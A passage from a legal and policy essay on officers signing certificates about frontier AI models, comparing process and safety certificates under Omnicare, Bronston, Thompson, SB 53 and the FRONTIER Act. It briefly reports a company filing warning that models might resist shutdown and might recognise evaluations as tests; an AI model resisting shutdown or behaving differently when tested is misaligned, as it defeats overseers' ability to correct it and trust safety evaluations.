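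A model can also add to the risk indirectly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary by thezvi, argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence leads other companies to race too. The specimen certificate probably leaves this out, since the risk a model "poses" most naturally means harm from that model.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that by building AI carefully, the company could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. This may be right, but it is a claim about the company as a whole and doesn't support a certificate about Model M. A drug that kills 1 patient in 100 may save lives if a rival would otherwise sell one that kills 5 in 100, but it still poses a risk of 1 in 100. An executive who privately takes "unreasonable" to mean "worse than what our rivals would release" could sign sincerely, but most readers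 would understand the word quite differently.

An officer who signs every year also can't rely for long on the danger being in the future. Amodei's 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027, so he might sign comfortably for the 2026 models and hesitate a year later. In the second essay, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This condition is much weaker than the certificate's, because an executive can believe safe AI is possible in general and still doubt the model the company is about to release.

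The words "and in the future" would make Lieu's certificate harder to sign than the specimen. An officer could truthfully certify that staff shut down every running copy of a model in a drill last month. But Wang and Soni (2026), who reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that it warned models might attempt to "resist shutdown". An Anthropic officer who signed Lieu's version would have to explain how both statements could be sincere.

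Outsiders have to infer what an executive believes from what the company does. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Such a delay is expensive, which suggests that his warnings are sincere. A sceptic could reply that only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Neither fact is strong evidence of what he thinks of a particular model.

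### Grounds for a sincere belief

Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's draft prospectus as warning that models' possible awareness of evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The draft adds that some capabilities may come to light only after the company has deployed a model and serious incidents have followed. In the public filing, Anthropic acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

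An officer who had signed that filing could still believe that Model M was acceptably safe. She might point to the company's tests, its safeguards and a record without catastrophes. But she would find it hard to call these strong grounds, because her company had told investors that the tests had a significant limitation. The honest course would be to sign a weaker statement, such as "our evaluations found no dangerous capability, and we think the model may have recognised some of them as tests".

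The process certificate is much easier to support. The officer can check the logs and dates and ask an outsider to do the same. Amodei proposes giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so they can verify that a company is following its safety practices and commitments. Their findings would be strong grounds for an officer's statement that the company had followed its framework.

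### A true certificate that reassures

An officer can sign a process certificate in good faith, knowing it is true, and still think the model is dangerous. Amodei argues in his September essay that investing in risk prevention is not enough unless companies also slow down. Someone who holds that view could certify every procedure at his company and still expect the procedures to fail to keep up with the models.

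The public may read the same certificate as reassurance that the system is safe. A specialist who sees "the company followed its published framework in all material respects" will want to know what the framework requires, but a hospital administrator choosing software may notice only that an executive has certified something about safety. A company that prints "certified under our safety framework" in its advertisements encourages that misreading.

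The word "disclosed" in the certificate may mislead in the same way. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An officer could truthfully certify that the company disclosed every evaluation its framework requires, even if the company had withheld an alarming result from a test the framework didn't mention.

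Literal truth may protect such an officer in a criminal case, but it doesn't make her honest if she is counting on the misreading. The simplest remedy is a second sentence in the certificate: "This statement does not express a view on whether any model is safe." A company could also agree not to use the certificate in marketing. Neither remedy would help a reader who never sees the full text or reveal the alarming test.

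### When an opinion misleads

US securities law has a fairly precise account of when an opinion is dishonest, which comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents, sold shares to the public using a registration statement, the document a company must file before it offers securities. In it, the company gave its opinion that it was obeying the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued.

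The funds relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or leaves out a material fact needed to keep the rest from misleading readers. The buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive. A lower court dismissed the case because the funds had not alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. An appeals court reinstated it, holding that the funds only had to allege that the opinion was wrong. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches.

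A sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a chief executive says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, when a competitor has just introduced a better one. Her statement is false, even if she hadn't heard about the competitor. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and does believe it, her statement is true. But if she says this knowing that they are second best, she has lied about what she believes, and section 11 applies.

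An opinion can contain a factual claim. If an executive says she believes her company's televisions are the best "because we use a patented technology" that competitors can't use, she is also stating that the company uses such a technology. If it doesn't, her statement is untrue, even if she sincerely holds the opinion.

A sincere opinion that contains no false facts can still mislead a reasonable investor if it omits facts about its basis. If a company states that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will expect it to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. The statement could mislead them if the company had consulted no lawyer, had ignored its lawyers' advice, or knew that the federal government took the opposite view. SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* summarises the point by explaining that speakers can be liable for implying a reasonable factual basis they did not have.

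The Court limited this third rule in two ways. A company does not have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, since investors don't expect all the evidence to support it. Readers also take hedges and surrounding text into account. The law firm Mintz (2015) explains that investors who sue must identify specific facts about what the company investigated or knew, such as a lawyer's warning about a particular contract. The funds had mentioned such a warning, and the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the funds had alleged enough.

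These rules protect investors, and no court appears to have applied them to an AI safety certificate. But a court interpreting SB 53's ban on misleading statements might well borrow them, and they are a good guide to honesty even where they are not legally binding.

Suppose four teams test Model M before its release. Three report nothing alarming. The fourth, the only one with biologists, finds that novices who used the model completed a hazardous planning exercise twice as often as novices without it. That team's leader sends the chief executive a memo advising against release. The chief executive releases the model and signs this statement: "We believe this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm."

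If she had told a colleague that the memo convinced her, the statement would be a lie about her own belief. She might still escape liability, because the Court said in a footnote that section 11 does not apply when a speaker disbelieves her opinion but it turns out to be correct. It is hard to prove that a model's risk was unreasonable, which makes the safety certificate hard to refute and could also protect someone who lied about believing the model safe.

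If she had added "because all four of our teams found no dangerous capability", she would have made a false claim that the memo alone would disprove. This is a good reason to make signers state their grounds, since no one can show that an unstated reason is false.

If she gave no reasons and sincerely disagreed with the memo, her honesty would depend on what the company did about it.

| What happened after the memo | Would leaving it out mislead? |
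| --- | --- |
| An outside laboratory repeated the exercise with more novices and found no effect | Probably not |
| The other three team leaders, none of them a biologist, outvoted the fourth | Probably |
| The chief executive never opened the memo | Probably, because readers expect a company's opinion to fit the information it has |
| The company described the finding in the system card, with its reasons for going ahead | Probably not, if the certificate refers readers to the card |

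The process certificate resembles the executive's first statement about televisions. It is a definite claim about the company's conduct, so even an honest mistake makes it false. An officer's lawyer will therefore want to add "we believe", which would turn a statement of fact into a statement of opinion. Drafters should refuse, because an officer can find out whether the company ran five evaluations. The phrase is appropriate in a safety certificate, where the signer is offering a belief.

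### How a chief executive comes to know

A chief executive rarely sees the evidence for a certificate herself. An engineer runs an evaluation, a team leader summarises the results, the head of safety summarises the summaries, and the chief executive reads two pages. Each of them may be honest, but a doubt that takes up a paragraph in the first report can easily disappear by the last.

Many public companies deal with this by using sub-certificates, in which subordinates certify their own part of the work to the officer who signs for the company. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't require them. For a process certificate, the leader of the biology team might sign something like this:

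> In 2026 my team ran every biology evaluation the framework requires on Models L and M. I compared the published results with the saved outputs, and they match.

This puts the question to the person best placed to answer it. Staying silent about a concern also becomes harder, because a team leader who would never have sent the chief executive an unprompted complaint may still refuse to sign, and the chief executive will then want to know why.

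Sub-certificates can also let a chief executive stay ignorant. If she collects 12 of them without asking a question, she has 12 people to blame but knows little more than before. Even if her subordinates are careful enough that each sub-certificate has a 98% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are correct is only about 78%. Checking two or three against the logs would give her much better grounds for signing, partly because the other signers would expect a check next year.

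Some failures occur in systems that no sub-certificate covers. For 11 months, the biological-weapons filters were off on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and the head of a team responsible for filters on customer products could have signed an accurate sub-certificate throughout. Somebody has to certify that the list of systems is complete, and that is probably the most difficult certificate to sign.

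Sub-certificates suit safety claims less well. If the teams for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control each certify that the risk in their area is "low", the chief executive still has to judge for herself whether the total risk is low and whether there is a danger that no team covers.

The phrase "based on my knowledge" is honest when the signer uses it to tell readers that she relied on others for things she could not check personally. But it can also be evasive. If every subordinate uses it too, the final certificate may mean only that nobody had heard of a problem. The reasoning in *Omnicare*, if applied here, would remove much of the protection the phrase offers, because a reasonable reader would expect an officer who refers to her knowledge to have made some effort to acquire it. A drafter can make that effort explicit by writing "based on my knowledge, after the inquiries listed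 below".

### Whether liability makes companies say less

A common objection to penalties for statements about risk is that companies will say less. A company that publishes an estimate that its model has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe gives much more evidence to anyone who later sues than a competitor that publishes only the word "low". JD Supra's *Omnicare and the "Reasonable Investor" Standard for Statements of Opinion* quotes Justice Scalia's related worry that the Court's test in *Omnicare* "invites roundabout attacks upon expressions of opinion". After an accident, lawyers would search the company's files for a memo left out of its published statement, and a large safety department will nearly always have one.

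The objection is particularly serious for the safety certificate. If Amodei had answered Khanna's question with a number, a prosecutor could quote that number against any safety certificate he signed later. His lawyers would tell him to stop publishing essays, and the public would lose warnings that are probably more useful than the certificate. The process certificate avoids this conflict because an executive can predict disaster in public and still truthfully certify that the company ran its tests.

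Liability for omissions gives a company a reason to mention everything. Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence of this, because it is part of a registration statement, the kind of document at issue in *Omnicare*. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle a risk factor like the end of civilisation. The version filed in October covers it at length, and risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages out of 277.

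Fear of lawsuits may also have made the warnings blander. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, while the prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose existential risks if companies operated it without enough safeguards. It also says the speed of AI development "could adversely affect our business". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger. But he is a critic who thinks the danger is very large, and every prospectus has a lot of conditional language, so we can't tell from one filing how much of the blandness came from fear of lawsuits.

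Mandatory disclosure removes the option of saying nothing. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and to report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, so the government would not depend entirely on the developer's candour. Such rules work well for facts such as test results and incidents, but less well for opinions. A law can force a company to assess a risk but can't easily stop it from rating the risk "low" without serious analysis.

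SB 53 has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that publishes an honest estimate with its reasoning should be safe even if the estimate proves wrong. The protection is incomplete because a court would decide after an accident whether the statement was reasonable, and cautious lawyers will still prefer vague words. Legislators could discourage this by limiting the exception to signers who state their grounds and any serious internal disagreement. An officer who wrote "about 1 in 500 a year, for the following reasons, though our head of biology disagrees" would then be safer in court than one who wrote "low".

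## What a prosecutor would have to prove

Signing a certificate dishonestly is not necessarily a crime. To convict an officer, a prosecutor must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. For a false certificate, the prosecutor must usually prove five elements: the officer made a statement, it was false, it was material, she knew it was false (and often acted willfully), and the offence covers the document she signed.

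Three federal offences are the likeliest candidates.

| Offence | What it covers | What it adds | Usual maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction | It needs no oath | 5 years |
| Perjury, 18 U.S.C. 1621 | Willfully stating, under oath or penalty of perjury, a material matter the person does not believe to be true | Its wording turns on the speaker's belief | 5 years |
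| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Using interstate communications in a scheme to get money or property by false pretences | It needs neither an oath nor a government filing | 20 years |

### A statement by the officer

A signature mostly settles the first element, for both specimen certificates, because it identifies who made the statement.

The words must also be capable of being true or false. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), Chief Justice Roberts recalls an earlier case in which the Court reversed a man's conviction for making false statements by depositing bad cheques, because a cheque doesn't assert any fact. A broken promise is not a false statement either, though a promise that an executive never meant to keep could be part of a fraud.

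The process certificate is plainly a statement of fact. A defence lawyer would argue that the safety certificate is only an opinion, but under the reasoning in *Omnicare* the signer is at least stating that she holds that opinion.

### Falsity and literal truth

To show that the process certificate is false, a prosecutor can pick one required evaluation and prove that the company never ran it. For the safety certificate, the prosecutor has to convince twelve jurors that the model's risk was higher than a reasonable level, even though the certificate has no figure for the model's risk or for a reasonable level.

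A statement can also mislead without being false. The leading perjury case on this is *Bronston v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1973. Samuel Bronston's film company had sought protection from its creditors, and at a hearing in 1966 a creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that the company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but he did not mention that he had also had a personal account in Switzerland.

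A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and the Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The statute punishes a witness for stating something he does not believe, but not for *implying* it, and Bronston believed what he said. The Court also thought the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived manual for federal prosecutors, repeats this point.

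The second reason applies less well to a certificate, because nobody cross-examines it. The Court observed in a footnote that fraud law is harsher on people who use true statements to create false impressions, since they choose and arrange the statements themselves. An officer who writes her own certificate has the same freedom. But if a legislature has fixed the wording, she is more like Bronston, and the legislature was responsible for making the wording precise.

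*Thompson* concerned a different offence, section 1014 of the same title, which covers false statements meant to influence certain financial bodies. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then $20,000, then $89,000. The bank failed, and a loan servicer sent him an invoice for about $269,000, including interest. He called to dispute it, saying he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him, and the lower courts upheld the conviction, reasoning that his statements were at least misleading.

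The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Section 1014 mentions only "false" statements, and false means "not true". The government conceded at the hearing that a surgeon who tells a patient he has done a hundred of these operations, when 99 of those patients died, is making a true but misleading statement. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find that Thompson's statements were false.

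Thompson's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that a statement is false if it does not match the objective facts, while whether it is misleading depends on how a reasonable hearer understands it. This distinction works well for a process certificate, which can be compared with objective facts, but is harder to apply to a claim about "unreasonable" risk.

Strictly, the holding covers only section 1014. Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* and Baker Botts' *When Is Misleading Not False* suggest that it could affect cases under similar statutes. Baker Donelson's *Thompson v. United States* goes further and treats it as a general rule for any statute that criminalises only "false" statements. The reasoning seems to support that broader reading, since the justices relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of "false".

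Section 1001 is a harder case because it covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones and has a separate clause on concealing a material fact by a trick, scheme or device. Federal Tax Crimes (2025), a blog on tax prosecutions, tentatively suggests that *Thompson* makes literal truth at least a slightly better defence in false-statement cases, but a textbook by the same writer says that true but misleading statements may violate section 1001. A prosecutor with a misleading certificate would probably rely on the concealment clause, which usually requires showing that the officer had a legal duty to disclose the missing fact. The reasoning in *Thompson* does not help a defendant under statutes that cover "misleading" statements, several of which the justices listed.

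Literal truth is a strong defence for a narrowly worded process certificate. If an offence covers only false statements, it probably doesn't apply to an officer who truthfully certifies the required disclosures while her company withholds an alarming result from another test. The defence is weaker if she signs a safety certificate. She has then made a claim about the model's overall risk, so she can't argue that the withheld result was outside the certificate's scope.

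Context limits the defence. In a separate opinion in *Thompson*, Justice Alito imagined a mother who finds an empty plate and asks her daughter whether she ate all the cookies. The girl ate all 12 but says "I ate three". That is true in isolation but false as an answer, because it implies she ate *only* three. A drafter can use this by having the form ask for every evaluation in which a model showed a dangerous capability. If the officer then lists three out of five, a jury could find the answer false.

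### Materiality

Section 1014 doesn't require a false statement to be material, but the other three offences do. A statement is material if it was capable of influencing a decision, even if it had no effect.

The prosecutor must prove materiality twice for the process certificate because it contains the words "in all material respects". The prosecutor must show that the lapse was serious enough to make the certificate false, and then that the false statement could have affected a decision. Both should be fairly easy to prove if a company released a model without its only biology evaluation, but doubtful if it left out a few challenges from one test, as OpenAI did with CVE-Bench.

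The safety certificate is stronger on this point, since almost any regulator would care whether a model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. But there has to be a decision for the certificate to influence. California doesn't approve releases under SB 53, so the prosecutor would probably have to point to the state's decision about whether to investigate. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A false certificate could clearly influence that decision.

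### Knowledge and willfulness

For the process certificate, the prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew something about her own company's conduct. Emails, minutes and calendars can show this. For the safety certificate, the prosecutor would have to prove that she knew the risk was unreasonable, and even specialists may not know whether it was. In practice, the case would depend on showing that she didn't believe her own statement.

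US courts generally treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A chief executive who tells her staff to hold back the biology results until she has signed therefore risks being treated as knowing what they show. Merely failing to open a memo is careless, which isn't enough to establish knowledge.

The chief executive who believed her head of safety about the five evaluations committed no offence by signing. But if the head of safety knew the truth, a prosecutor could charge him even though he signed nothing, because federal law punishes a person who willfully causes someone else to do the criminal act.

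Willfulness is much easier to prove if the officer signs below a warning that a false certificate is a crime, because the warning is evidence that the officer knew lying was unlawful.

### Where the certificate goes

Whether an offence covers the certificate depends largely on who receives it, and this works the same way for both specimens.

| Destination | Section 1001 | Perjury | Wire fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
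| Filed with a state agency | Usually not | Under state law, if the officer signs under penalty of perjury | Only if it is part of a scheme to get money or property |
| Filed with a federal agency | Yes | Under federal law, if the officer signs under penalty of perjury | Same |
| Only published | No, unless someone later submits it in a federal matter | Generally not | Same |

A published certificate is therefore the hardest to prosecute. Wire fraud could apply if the company used it to win customers or investors, but the prosecutor would have to prove a scheme to defraud as well as the lie. A specific process claim would help the prosecutor, because a defendant can dismiss "our model is safe" as sales talk more easily than "we ran this test in March".

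A weakness in relying on SB 53 disclosures is that a large developer publishes most of its statements about compliance without sending them to the state, and criminal law covers that kind of statement least. The developer mainly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

### The clauses written for AI

California's SB 53 contains two bans on false statements, which match the two kinds of claim quite closely. The first bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The second bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about implementing or complying with their frameworks. Only large developers face the civil penalty (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025), so a smaller developer that lied about risk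 would break the first ban without facing it.

SB 53's word "misleading" can cover true statements that *Thompson* left uncovered. The officer who certified the required tests while hiding the alarming one could put her company in breach, even though everything she certified was true.

Neither ban requires knowledge, and the Act's exception covers only statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely announces that the company followed its framework, without asking anyone whether it had, meets the first condition but probably not the second.

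Legislators added this exception late in the process. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among several changes meant to address opposition to the bill. Another change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest developers that face the penalty, the maximum fell from about 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2% per violation.

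The exception is easier to defend than the penalty cut because it addresses the main complaint about SB 1047. It protects substantive claims much more than process claims, since announcing a test that never took place is rarely reasonable. The lower penalty benefits honest and dishonest companies alike, and a large developer might see $1 million as a small price for avoiding an embarrassing admission.

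Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject that its report on a new model must cover. These subjects include its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. Literal truth would be no defence if the statement conveyed a false impression, as Bronston's answer about Zurich did. But the ban covers only that report, not an annual certificate, a press release or a chief executive's essay.

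The bill has the same good-faith exception as SB 53, but the exception adds little, because a developer that knows its statement is inaccurate can hardly be making it in good faith. The important difference between the two texts is how they treat carelessness.

| What the developer did | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, in the report on a new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lied about a material fact | Violation | Violation |
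| Made a false statement sincerely, without checking | Violation | Probably no violation |
| Made a false statement sincerely, on reasonable grounds | No violation | No violation |
| Used true statements to mislead on purpose | Violation | Violation |

The U.S. House bill caps penalties at $1 million per violation but counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation while it stayed online, the penalty for 30 days could reach $30 million. Another clause penalises material misrepresentations and omissions in the reports that the largest developers would send to the Department of Commerce after an outside assessment.

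All these penalties are civil and fall on the company. A civil case is easier to win than a criminal one, because the government normally has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. The FRONTIER Act requires signatures from two outside individuals, the auditor who checks compliance and the lead assessor at an independent verification organization (IVO), but not from the developer's own executives, who are likely to know more than either.

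To hold an executive liable, a legislature would have to require a named officer to sign, apply the ban to that officer as well as to the company, and set a personal penalty. If the penalty is criminal, the offence should require knowledge that the statement was false. Imprisoning someone for a sincere but unreasonable statement would revive the objections critics raised to SB 1047, and this time they would be justified.

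Existing offences could do some of this work. If Congress required an officer to file the process certificate with the Department of Commerce, section 1001 would apply to the signer without any new crime. The reports that developers would file under the FRONTIER Act could already expose the people who knowingly put false statements in them. California could add "under penalty of perjury" to a certificate filed with the state, as its privacy agency has done. But perjury doesn't cover a true certificate that misleads, and section 1001 may not either, so a drafter who wants to catch one should write a new offence:

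> An officer who signs this certificate knowing that it is false or misleading in a material respect commits an offence.

### A skipped evaluation

Suppose a federal law requires a company to file the specimen process certificate with the Department of Commerce. The company's framework requires a trial before each release to test whether the model helps novices with biological-weapons work. On 3 November, the head of biology emails the chief executive to say that the contractor cannot run the trial on Model M until January. The chief executive replies, "Understood, but we can't move the date." The company releases the model on 10 November, and in mid-January, before the trial has begun, she signs the certificate for the past year.

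The prosecutor would have:

- the version of the framework in force on 10 November, which names the trial
- the release announcement
- the contractor's records, which show no trial of Model M
- the email and her reply
- the head of biology as a witness

This evidence covers every element. She signed the certificate, and the contractor's records show that the certificate is false. The trial was the company's main test of a catastrophic risk, so its absence was material. Section 1001 covers a federal filing. Her reply shows that she knew, though proving willfulness might take a little more, such as the warning above the signature.

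She could claim to have forgotten one email among thousands, but her reply makes that hard to believe. Her best defence would be that she thought another test had met the requirement. Suppose the company had given the model a multiple-choice biology exam, and its lawyer had advised her that this was enough. If the framework required only "an evaluation of biological risk", a jury might well have a reasonable doubt about whether the certificate was false, let alone whether she knew it. But in this example the framework names the trial, so the defence would probably fail.

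If the contractor ran the trial later and found nothing alarming, the certificate would still be false, because the framework required the trial before release. The executive's lawyer could cite the result to argue that the false statement was immaterial, but that argument would probably fail, since nobody knew the result when she signed.

### A disaster after experts had disagreed

Suppose the law requires the specimen safety certificate instead. Before signing, the chief executive consults five outside experts on Model M. Three put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 a year, which they consider acceptable. Two put it at about 1 in 50 and advise against release. She sides with the majority and signs. Within a year, a group uses the model to help make a pathogen, and 80 people die.

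The prosecutor would have the group's conversations with the model, the five experts' reports, the company's test results, its emails about the decision and an investigation into the disaster. This is probably more evidence than in the first case, and the harm is far worse. The conversations could prove that the model contributed to the deaths, but the certificate did not rule this out.

The disaster is evidence about the size of the risk, because it was 20 times as likely if the two dissenters were right than if the other three were. A juror who started by giving all five experts equal weight should now be about 93% confident in the dissenters' figure. If the juror also thinks a risk of 1 in 50 a year is unreasonable, as most people surely would, the prosecutor has a respectable argument that the certificate was false.

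But the chief executive didn't have this evidence when she signed. She had five reports, three of which supported her. Her strongest defence is that she believed the majority, and nothing in the file contradicts it. The prosecutor would need more, such as proof that she had heard from the two dissenters first and then looked for three experts who would disagree with them, though even that might show only that she wanted reassurance.

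Jurors may find this hard to accept after 80 deaths, and an officer might reasonably fear that they would judge her in hindsight. A judge can tell them to consider only what she knew at the time, but can't make them forget the rest. This risk is the best reason for executives to worry about criminal penalties for safety claims, even though the law on knowledge favours them.

A civil case against the company would be more promising. Under SB 53, California could argue that the certificate was misleading because it left out serious disagreement among the experts. The company would reply that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The outcome might depend on whether the company had published the dissenters' views.

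### When the signer did not believe it

The second prosecution would be much easier if the chief executive had written to a co-founder the night before she signed: "The two dissenters are right. This model is going to get people killed, but we need the revenue." The prosecutor could then prove her state of mind from her own words, without asking the jury to choose between experts. Criminal law can therefore reach safety certificates.

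A prosecutor could still have trouble proving falsity, because the specimen certification makes a claim about the model, not about the executive's beliefs. Her lawyer could argue that the risk had been reasonable all along. A jury would probably reject that argument after a disaster, but might accept it if nobody had been hurt.

Starting the certificate with "I believe" would largely solve this. The officer would then be making a claim about what she believes, and the message would be direct evidence that the claim was false, whatever the true risk. The phrase normally protects the signer, but here it would make a deliberate lie easier to prosecute.

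Such messages will be rare, and some will be ambiguous. People in AI companies joke about the end of the world, and an anxious remark may not be someone's considered view. An executive who intends to lie can also keep her doubts out of writing. A skipped evaluation is harder to hide, because a real one produces records and several people will know whether they worked on it. She could ask staff to fabricate the records, but that would give the prosecutor more witnesses and probably another crime to charge.

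## How false certificates have been punished in other fields

No AI executive appears to have stood trial over a false safety certificate, so evidence about how such a case might go has to come from other fields, where regulators or prosecutors have challenged comparable signed or published claims.

| Case | Claim | Kind of claim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthSouth | A quarterly report complied with the reporting rules and fairly presented the company's finances | Mainly substantive | A jury acquitted the chief executive in 2005 |
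| New York's Part 500 | The company materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules last year | Process | Companies paid penalties of around $2 million |
| SolarWinds | The company followed particular security practices | Process | The SEC dropped its case in 2025 |
| Danielle Hillmer | A cloud platform had the security controls that federal rules require | Process | A grand jury indicted her in December 2025 |
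| Volkswagen | Diesel cars met US emissions limits | Substantive, with a fixed limit | Two employees received prison sentences of 84 and 40 months |
| Peanut Corporation of America | Shipments were free of salmonella | Substantive, with a laboratory test | Two brothers received prison sentences of 28 and 20 years |

These are well-documented cases and not a random sample, so they don't show how often prosecutions succeed.

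### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, an Alabama company, ran rehabilitation hospitals and clinics. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of its founder and chief executive, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, alleges that executives added about $2.7 billion of fictitious income to the books from 1996 onwards. When the real results fell short of Wall Street's expectations, accounting staff made false entries, which some participants called "filling the hole".

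Section 906 took effect on 30 July 2002, while this was going on. About two weeks later, according to the indictment, Scrushy certified that the company's quarterly report fully complied with the reporting rules and fairly presented its finances in all material respects. Prosecutors charged him over that certificate. They also charged him with causing the then chief executive and finance chief to sign a false one in November 2002, and with trying to get the finance chief to sign another in March 2003.

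Before his trial, Scrushy argued that section 906 was unconstitutionally vague. Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected this argument in November 2004 in *United States v. Scrushy*. She reasoned that "material" has a long history in securities law and that auditors have long worked with the idea of fair presentation. An AI executive could raise the same objection to a certificate of "no unreasonable risk", and a court would have less history to rely on. Negligence law has long used "unreasonable", but not to set an acceptable probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe.

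Bowdre also accepted the government's own summary of what it had to prove, which was that Scrushy knew the report was materially false, knew the law forbade him to certify it, and specifically intended to break the law. Prosecutors had chosen the willful version of the offence, the harder of the two to prove.

Few doubted that HealthSouth's accounts were false. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reports that fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and that five of them, all former finance chiefs, testified against Scrushy. He argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. After a four-month trial and three weeks of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all charges.

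Much of the indictment's evidence of knowledge consists of meetings and conversations with other executives. Those who had pleaded guilty could hope for lighter sentences if they testified, which gave the defence an obvious reason to question their testimony. In the invented case of the skipped evaluation, the chief executive had replied in writing to a specific warning, and that reply is much harder to dispute than a colleague's account of a meeting.

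The verdict is weak evidence about section 906. One lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought that if the jurors had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, finding that he had signed a false certificate would have been the next logical step. Another pointed out that the certificate was easy to overlook in the 37-page verdict form. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that jurors with some business experience in a neutral city would have convicted Scrushy quickly. In 2009 an Alabama judge, deciding a shareholders' suit under the lower civil standard of proof, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

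The need to sign may also have led some insiders to resist the fraud. In August 2002, according to the indictment, some accounting staff refused to make any more false entries, and a senior officer balked at signing the quarterly report because it contained false information. Scrushy allegedly agreed to stop inflating income and offered the officer a job as finance chief of a "clean" part of the business that the company planned to spin off. This was the first quarterly report under the new Act, but the indictment does not attribute the officer's reluctance to the certificate.

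### How often anyone enforces the certificates

No one seems to have published a count of prosecutions under section 906. Four years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, Madigan wrote in *SOX* that "just a handful of cases" over violations of the Act had reached court. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley* (2012), a law-firm commentary, reports one explanation for the lack of cases after the financial crisis, which is that federal prosecutors began to doubt their "ability to convince a jury that criminality has occurred" in technical financial cases after a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge-fund managers in 2009. A trial over the risk from an AI model would be even more technical.

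The SEC can bring a civil action against an officer over a false section 302 certificate without proving a deliberate lie, since negligence is enough. But it brought fewer than two dozen such actions between 2020 and 2024, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), a summary of a study by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg. In the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, the SEC filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds. Nearly all the certificate claims were added to fraud cases. In over 20 years, the SEC has apparently brought one case based only on a knowingly false certificate and none based only on a negligent one. It usually targeted executives of small companies.

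The two authors see this as a deliberate policy of sparing senior executives at large companies. They may be right, but prosecutors and regulators also have a practical reason. A false financial certificate accompanies a false financial report, which is already unlawful, so if they can prove the fraud, they gain little by also pursuing the false certificate.

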